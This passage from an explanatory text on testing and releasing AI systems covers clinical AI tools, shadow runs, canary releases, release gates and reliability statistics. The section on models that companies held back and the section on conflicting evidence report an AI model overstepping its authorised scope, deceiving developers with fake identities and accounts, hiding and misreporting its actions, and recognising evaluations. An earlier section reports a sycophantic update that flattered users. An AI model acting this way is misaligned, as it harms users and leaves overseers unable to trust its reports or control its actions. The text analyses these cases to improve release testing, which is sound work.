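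In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) examined what happened when nurses used the system. They visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Google had designed the system to reject poor photographs so that its results would be accurate. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%, which would fit Beede's observation that lighting differed between clinics. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or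 editing pictures.

The internet connection was also a problem. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

None of these problems was a wrong diagnosis. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between 2018 and 2020, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. That figure doesn't include the working day a patient with healthy eyes loses because of a dark photograph. A stress test with dark images could have predicted the rejections, but probably not how they would affect patients and nurses.

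During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists looked at the rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The system had clear benefits when it worked, and Beede described one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own as "unstoppable" with it. HIT Consultant later reported that the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings and that Google was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand.

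### A clinical assistant in Kenya

AI Consult, a more recent tool, uses the language model GPT-4o to check the notes that clinicians type at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can open, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Most patients at Penda see clinical officers, who have less training than physicians.

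*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda's clinical team wrote user acceptance criteria first and then revised the tool repeatedly. The team initially considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The same advice was useful a few minutes earlier, so the team moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. An early version also showed nothing when it found no problem, which left clinicians waiting in case a warning was coming, until the team added a green tick.

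Other faults appeared only after the rollout began in January 2025. Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool's advice was arriving too late because so many clinicians were using it at once. Engineers reduced the average delay to less than three seconds. Red alerts were also not reliably visible in the early weeks. In those weeks, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another examination of the child's breathing. Reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

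Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the AI tool. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which funded the study. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had it. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, but 21 others with access didn't answer. Among patients reached by telephone, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

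A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
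|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Median patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician who had the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show whether patients benefited. Co-author Bilal Mateen says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

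In a sample of 2,000 visits from the trial, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had used AI Consult. This is encouraging, but the experts judged the care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care.

### Overreliance and misread confidence

Giving a competent person an accurate model doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which GPT-4 did well on its own, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. One explanation is that people follow the model's wrong advice and ignore its correct advice.

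*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Underreliance was common in the Kenyan trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of these the clinician had not fully followed the advice.

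Overreliance is harder to detect because it shows only when the model is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong AI answers misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations. If all 12 cases came from those 120, a wrong answer misled the pathologist 10% of the time. The 10% figure is a better guide to what would happen if the model became less accurate.

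Users can also take an answer's style or supporting material as a sign that it is right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, they were more likely to accept the model's advice, whether right or wrong, when it came with a source that seemed to support it. With such a source, the share who adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer rose from 34% to 77%, and the share who resisted incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have read the source generously because they already believed the answer.

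The choice of testers and conditions affects how much overreliance a test finds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the evidence for overreliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work than when paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, found that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's estimate on the final judgement. The shop should therefore run the test with its own clerks, working at the pace of a busy Monday.

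Suppose that the refund assistant also suggests a decision on each request it sends to a clerk. The team picks 40 past requests whose right answers are known and plants wrong suggestions in ten of them. Twelve clerks decide the requests with the suggestions, and 12 others decide the same requests without them:

| Share of right decisions | 30 requests with a right suggestion | 10 requests with a wrong suggestion | All 40 |
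|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who saw the suggestions | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Clerks who didn't | 85% | 80% | 84% |

The totals are almost equal, but they come from a test in which a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. If only 5% are wrong in daily use, clerks with suggestions will be right 93% of the time and clerks without them 85%. At these rates, the suggestions help as long as fewer than about 29% of them are wrong. The fall from 80% to 55% still matters, because a fraudster who learns how to get a wrong suggestion will often get past the clerk too. The team could try showing the reasons for suspicion first and the suggestion only after the clerk has made a choice, then repeat the test.

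### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, then compares what they do or say. It reaches far more people than an observed session, and they use the product in their own setting for their own purposes. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well in such a test, and withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to make some kinds of response more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together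 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

The update went through OpenAI's usual review:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared data | Generally good |
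| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No measure of sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The expert testers did not name it either, though some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The company had to decide whether a few testers' vague unease justified holding back an update with good metrics, and it chose to release the update.

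The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

If a tester feels uneasy about a release, that is a good reason to run another test before deciding. It isn't enough reason to block the release, because a company that always did so would release very little. In this case, OpenAI could have written a hundred messages in the voice of people who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash, and compared the old and new versions' replies. That would have taken much less work than the rollback.

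OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It added sycophancy to its release evaluations and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase to let interested users try some models and comment before release. These commitments address the decision that went wrong, but they still depend on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to delay a launch.

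OpenAI had also underestimated how much people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company says it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does little harm when someone shares a poem, but it is dangerous when they ask whether to stop taking their medicine. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people may rely too heavily on language models for emotional support and relationship advice. Testers would miss such conversations if they based test tasks only on a product's intended purpose.

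### Why approval can differ from benefit

Users often can't tell whether an answer they enjoyed was right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality on average than other answers, although the experiments showed that sycophancy could harm their judgement. The problem predates chatbots. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were content if they got the medicine they felt they needed.

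Users rate an answer within seconds, but its consequences may take weeks to appear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but a person can remain satisfied with bad advice for years.

Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. Penda's clinicians rated 12.5% of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive, but the clinicians' opinions of the unrated responses are unknown.

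The refund team can guard against this by measuring an outcome as well as an opinion. Suppose it runs an A/B test of two messages for customers whose requests have gone to a clerk, with 1,000 customers for each:

| Message | Thumbs-up, among customers who rated it | Customers who wrote again within a week |
|---|---|---|
| A: "A clerk will decide by tomorrow and may refuse the refund." | 71% | 12% |
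| B: "Good news! We're taking care of your refund." | 84% | 23% |

Customers prefer B when they read it, but nearly twice as many have to write again, probably because they expected money that didn't arrive. Naming repeat messages as the deciding measure in the plan, before the test starts, prevents anyone from choosing B for its ratings. Ratings still help find answers that annoy people, and a low rating is worth checking even when the payment records are in order.

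### What a small panel can miss

Most acceptance tests that involve watching users have few participants, because each session takes an hour or more. A small panel can miss a problem that affects 5% of users. With 20 randomly chosen testers, the chance that none of them encounters it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Share of users affected | Missed by 5 testers | Missed by 20 testers | Missed by 60 testers | Missed by 300 testers |
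|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 55% | 5% |

These figures assume that the problem always appears during an affected tester's session and that the observer notices it. If it appears in only half of those sessions, a test with 20 people will miss the 5% problem 60% of the time.

Choosing testers deliberately can help more than adding testers at random. If 10% of customers write in Polish and the assistant confuses half of them, the problem affects 5% of all customers. In a random panel of 20, there is a 36% chance that no tester encounters it. If the panel includes five Polish speakers, that chance falls to 0.5⁵, or 3%. The team has to suspect that language matters before it can recruit this way. It also has to correct for the extra Polish speakers before using the panel's overall success rate as an estimate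 for all customers.

Even with a random panel, such estimates are rough. Three of the 20 customers in the earlier example wrongly believed the shop had paid them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all customers who would make this mistake runs from about 3% to 38%. The result is enough to show that the message needs rewriting, but not to predict how many complaints the shop would get.

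A pass mark is also unreliable when the panel is small. If 18 of 20 customers must finish without help, a system that only 80% of all customers could use unaided would still pass 21% of the time. With 60 customers and a pass mark of 54, the same system would pass only 3% of the time, while a system that 95% could use unaided would pass 97% of the time.

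## Shadow runs, partial release and the decision to release

Twenty acceptance testers produce a few dozen conversations, while customers send the refund assistant 2,000 requests a day. The last stages before full use run the new version on those real requests. At first its decisions affect nobody, and then they apply to a growing share of customers. Before each step, somebody has to decide whether to continue.

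### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the current version keeps serving customers while the new one receives a copy of every request. The team records what the new version would have done and uses none of it. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends this step before any customer sees a new model. Suppose the shop does it for a week:

| 14,000 requests | Current version paid | Current version sent to a clerk |
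|---|---|---|
| New version would pay | 11,480 | 280 |
| New version would send to a clerk | 420 | 1,820 |

The 700 requests (5%) on which the versions disagree are the ones worth reading. Clerks have already decided the 280 that only the new version would have paid. If they found 14 frauds among them, the new version would let through two frauds a day that clerks now catch. The other 420 are harder to judge, because the current version paid them at once and some frauds come to light only weeks later. Nobody looks at the 11,480 requests that both versions would pay, so a fault the versions share stays hidden unless a clerk checks a random sample.

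A shadow run exposes differences between test data and live data, such as new slang, orders with 40 items, or a field that is empty only on the live server. The shop bears most of the risk. It pays for twice the computing, and the extra queries may slow the order database for everyone. The new version must not hold a working payment key, or some customers will be refunded twice. The shop also has to check that it is allowed to send customers' messages to a second supplier.

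A shadow run cannot show how customers would react to the new version, because they never see its replies. The comparison between the two versions is therefore sound only up to the first message where they differ. Suppose the current version asks for the order number and the new one would have asked for a photograph of the damage. The customer sends the order number, so the new version receives an answer to a question it didn't ask, and its later replies are weak evidence of how the conversation would have gone.

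Actions cause the same difficulty for an agent. A mock can report a successful payment to the new version, but it doesn't change the customer's balance or behaviour. If the current version leaves a claim waiting for a clerk, the customer may write again two hours later. The new version, which has already recorded the claim as paid, then receives a second claim that the customer wouldn't have sent if the payment had been real. A fraudster might have sent ten more claims after a real payment, and none of them would appear in the shadow run.

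Developers of general models can use recorded work in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Recorded work is useful partly because a model may be less likely to recognise it as a test than it would an invented scenario.

### Canary releases

In a canary release, a small share of customers gets the new version, which sends them real replies and payments. The team can see whether these customers understand the replies, write again and receive their money. They bear the risk of errors, usually without knowing they have a different version, so the shop should limit the possible damage. For example, if the canary's refunds normally total about €3,000 a day, the code can stop paying once the day's total reaches €5,000 and send the remaining requests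 to clerks.

The team should assign customers to the canary at random and keep each one on the same version, since a customer who switches halfway through a conversation gets confusing replies. It should compare the canary customers with those using the current version in the same week, because the previous week's figures may differ due to something like a sale.

A small canary measures rates poorly. With 5% of the traffic, the new version handles 700 requests in a week. If the true success rate has fallen from 84% to 81%, the shop has only about an even chance of a statistically significant result. Anthropic's canary groups failed to reveal its serving bugs in 2025, probably in part for this reason. Checking the figures every day and stopping at the first bad result causes more false alarms. Ten evenly spaced looks at a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raise the overall rate to about 19%.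 It is better to check rates at times fixed in the plan, and to stop the canary between those times only if an invariant is broken.

### What 100,000 requests can reveal

A fault that occurs with probability p on each request should occur np times on average in n independent requests. The formula for repeated attacks gives the chance of at least one occurrence, about 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. In 100,000 requests, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 should appear about ten times, while one that occurs once in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

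Somebody must also notice it. If staff notice each occurrence with probability d, the chance that they notice at least one is about 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖᵈ:

| How often the fault occurs | Expected occurrences in 100,000 requests | Chance that it occurs at all | Chance that staff notice it, if d = 30% | Chance that staff notice it, if d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 39% |
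| Once in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% | 5% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

Double payments belong in the last column, because few customers complain about receiving too much. But a program that compares payments with orders every night would find nearly all of them, raising d from 5% to almost 100%. This has about the same effect as increasing the traffic 20 times. The nightly check is also the shop's only practical choice, since the whole shop takes 50 days to receive 100,000 requests and a 5% canary would take 1,000 days.

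The formula assumes that occurrences of a fault are independent. A fault that occurs only on the last day of the month breaks this assumption because its occurrences are clustered. A canary that runs from the 5th to the 12th will miss it, however many requests it handles.

### Staged expansion

If the canary goes well, the team widens the release in steps. The refund team's plan might look like this:

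| Stage | Share of customers | Length | Requests handled by the new version so far | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 fault has occurred | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 fault has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 5% | 1 week | 700 | 50% | 7% |
| Second stage | 25% | 1 week | 4,200 | 99% | 34% |
| Third stage | 50% | 2 weeks | 18,200 | Over 99.9% | 84% |

Most of the evidence comes from the later stages, when many more customers are exposed. The early stages mainly keep a common and serious fault from reaching everyone.

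A wider release also changes the conditions. In the shadow run, the new version sent one more request in every hundred to clerks than the current version did. That is one extra request a day in the canary, which nobody will notice, and 20 a day after full release. A fraudster who finds a weakness during the canary can exploit it only from accounts in the 5%, but after full release can exploit it from any account. Losses from fraud may take weeks to surface, so the plan should specify how long to wait for slow evidence at each stage before starting the next.

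AI companies often choose their early users rather than drawing them at random. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to select partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, companies had no access until an administrator switched it on, as The Next Web (2026) reports, and OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refused fewer legitimate requests. Choosing partners is a sensible way to limit misuse of a model that can attack computer systems, but it reveals little about how the model will treat ordinary users, who may ask for medical advice or give up after one confusing reply, as security teams do not.

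### Rollback

Rolling back means returning users to the previous version. Pandey recommends automatic rollback if a measured result gets worse during a canary, and testing the procedure in advance. He has seen teams discover during an incident that their "instant rollback" took 40 minutes and three approvals. On its busiest day, the refund assistant receives 20,000 requests instead of the usual 2,000, with 50 arriving each minute in the peak hour. A 40-minute delay in that hour would send 2,000 more requests to the faulty version.

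The refund team can rehearse a rollback during the canary by sending everyone back to the old version on a quiet morning and timing how long it takes. The rehearsal should include conversations already under way and records that the new version has written. If the new version saves reasons from a longer list, the old version may not be able to read them. One person on duty should be able to start a rollback without asking for approval, since a late rollback may do much more harm than a needless one.

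A rollback doesn't recover money the assistant has already paid out or withdraw a promise a customer has already read, so the plan also needs a way to find and contact the people affected. A shop that rents its language model can return to an older model only if the supplier still offers it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't roll back the release because other people have copies.

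### Release gates

A release gate turns the evidence into a decision. A failed blocking criterion stops the release. A failed advisory criterion doesn't, but somebody has to answer it in writing. Here is the refund team's gate before the second stage:

| Criterion | Kind | Who may overrule it | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment above €100 without a clerk's approval | Blocking | Nobody | No violations | Pass |
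| Right reason in at least 94% of messages in each language | Blocking | Head of customer service | 92% in Polish | Exception: Polish messages stay on the old version |
| 99% of requests answered within 10 seconds | Blocking | Head of engineering | 99.3% | Pass |
| No more repeat messages than with the current version | Advisory | Release owner | 13%, up from 12% | Go on; check again after a week |
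| Concerns from clerks | Advisory | Release owner | Two clerks find the replies pushy | Test 100 more replies first |

Anyone who may overrule a criterion should answer for the harm it guards against, and their bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date. An exception should be narrow and have an end date. The Polish exception is reasonable because it removes the customers at risk from the release, but it would be unreasonable to go ahead with them included and promise to fix the problem later.

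If too many criteria can block a release, false alarms will get managers used to overruling them, including the ones that matter. The opposite mistake is to leave advisory warnings unanswered, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. A company can check its habits by counting the exceptions it made each year and finding out what happened after each one.

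Pandey lists six gates, each with a named owner and a pass/fail criterion. One is a plan for noticing when the model stops working as the world changes. He cites long experience as evidence but doesn't compare teams with and without such gates.

### Conflicting evidence

Suppose the held-out score rises by a point, but more customers in the canary write in again. The team should not average the two results, because they measure different things. It should keep the release at its present size while it finds out whether the customers, the dates or the measures differ. The canary result deserves more weight on questions about customers, but one confirmed violation of an invariant is still enough to decide against release.

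According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra did not attempt to go beyond its authorised scope in testing. On September 28, 25 days after the release, the UK government's AISI reported that in its simulations the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks, in which the model created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts arguing against accurate security reviews.

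Both results can be correct because the scenarios differed, but finding no failures in one set doesn't cancel the failures found in another. AISI noted that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets it had said were real.

### What to record

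The record of a release decision should identify the exact version of everything that affects behaviour: model, prompt, harness, thresholds and training data. It should include both failed and passed results, every exception and the name of the person who granted it, the faults the team knowingly accepted, and the events that would trigger a rollback. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) also recommends recording, for each test, the oracle, the severity of a failure, the person responsible for a repair, and the changes that require the team to rerun it.

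Kota shows why a ticked box is poor evidence. Suppose a product lets users refuse to have their data used for training. A tester who switches the setting off and sees a confirmation message has checked only that the message appears. Kota's test creates similar events just before and just after the switch, then searches the tables and exports that feed training to see which events reached them.

The team should keep the record open after the release, because the figures behind a decision can turn out to be wrong. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because a wrong setting had affected the earlier evaluation. By then, the model had been on sale for 19 days. If such an error affects a blocking criterion, the person who approved the release should have to decide again.

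### Models that companies held back

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's document on severe risks. This was the right response to an inconclusive result about a severe harm, because the developer should have to show that a release is safe. OpenAI released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model had reached the critical level and says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

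During the wait, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, which probably needed it because most of it dated from 2023. But a company that rewrites its criteria while a model is waiting for approval should disclose which version it applied, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the new criteria are better or just easier to meet. Anthropic has also changed its rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it rolled back in February an earlier commitment to pause the training of models it could not control.

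OpenAI went further on September 28, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model had used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking, and had tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

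The two faults are worse together, because users need an honest report to find out that an agent has overstepped. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release the model. It had described the model as state-of-the-art in software engineering, science and several other fields, and its developer conference was the next day. The gate therefore seems to have blocked the release regardless of the model's abilities, as a blocking criterion should.

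OpenAI's decision to shelve its newest model protected only people outside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, where a gate on public release has no effect. A company needs an earlier gate for internal use, with its own criteria.

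OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. Seven weeks later, on November 17, it released GPT-6.2 Astra simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, Codex and its service for developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

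Leaving out an obstacle is milder than lying about an action, so OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both models. An outsider would need the threshold and both models' scores to check this. Mowshowitz argues that an equal score is a decline, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenges harder. If he is right, a criterion that only compares each version with the previous one is too weak for models that recognise when they are being tested.

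In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had decided in November to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He said that no incident had prompted the pause. Such a pause works as a release gate only if somebody has decided how good the filters must be and who measures them. Otherwise the company can end it whenever a competitor's launch makes it harder to wait.

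### Features that passed and then failed

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys companies about their AI agents and language-model features. According to Kota, VentureBeat has repeatedly found that roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had shipped something in the past 12 months that passed their internal tests and later failed in use. In the October 2026 survey the figure was 42%, and about half of those failures reached customers.

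These numbers count companies with at least one failure in a year, not the share of releases that failed. If every company ships 20 features a year and each feature has a 3% chance of passing the tests and then failing, about 46% of companies will report a failure, even though 97% of the features were fine.

Kota quotes the percentages without giving the number of respondents or saying how VentureBeat chose them. With 100 respondents, a result of 42% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way, so the range from 42% to 52% could be entirely due to sampling error. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as a failure, and some will not have heard about every failure in their company.

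The same survey found that 24% of respondents let AI agents deploy changes without human review, and that these companies reported far more failures that slipped past testing. Review may well catch faults, but companies that skip it probably also ship more changes, which would produce more failures even if review made no difference. The surveys are good evidence that many companies have had systems pass internal tests and then fail, but they can't show how much worse these companies would have done without the tests.

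### Government testing and legal duties

In the United States, government testing of AI models before release is voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

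OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and people who defend computer systems. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* adds that President Trump had recently signed an executive order providing for a voluntary process in which companies share models with the government 30 days ahead.

In the UK, AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. The GPT-6 Astra system card, dated the day of the release, has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. AISI can publish its findings but has no legal power to stop a release.

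Jackson approves of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. A company loses money and customers by waiting, and its competitors may not wait at all, so he wants governments to have the power to assess models and decide on their release. The drawback, which OpenAI raised in its complaint about GPT-5.6, is that useful tools arrive later. Both concerns are reasonable, and much depends on how quickly the review is done. A 30-day review would add little delay to a release plan that already waits four weeks before going beyond half the users, if the two can overlap. The argument for letting an outside body decide is strongest when a model could harm people who never chose to use it, since they have no say in the company's decision and no way to opt out.

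Under Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must test it before putting it on the market or into service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

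Article 60 covers testing Annex III systems in real conditions before they reach the market, which would probably include a canary release. The provider needs an approved plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A shop can easily pay a refund that the system wrongly refused, but an employer can hardly reverse an applicant's rejection once somebody else has the job.

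## How much passed tests show about rare and unforeseen failures

If the refund assistant handles 10,000 test requests without a wrong payment, its true error rate may be zero, or just too low to show up in 10,000 tries. Suppose each request fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n requests in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the team needs the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

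(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 requests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At the shop's 2,000 requests a day, that could still mean about four wrong payments a week. The shop can probably accept this, since the assistant pays at most €100 at a time. A service with a million requests a day could have 300 failures a day after passing the same test. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in a million would take three million requests without a failure, and the shop would need more than four years to receive that many.

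A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Fixing the fault doesn't restore the old limit, because the repair may have introduced a new fault that only further testing would reveal.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), apply the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a fatal failure, then n clean miles give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ that the car is at least that reliable. Solving for n gives:

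n = ln(1 − C) / ln R = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would lengthen the test. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, or 8.8 billion miles. More common events need much less driving. Police reports record 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars cause injuries no more often than human drivers do.

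Aircraft controls have to meet stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years for a failure on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

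Removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement helps little. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a team can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this description, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But a person or program also has to judge each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

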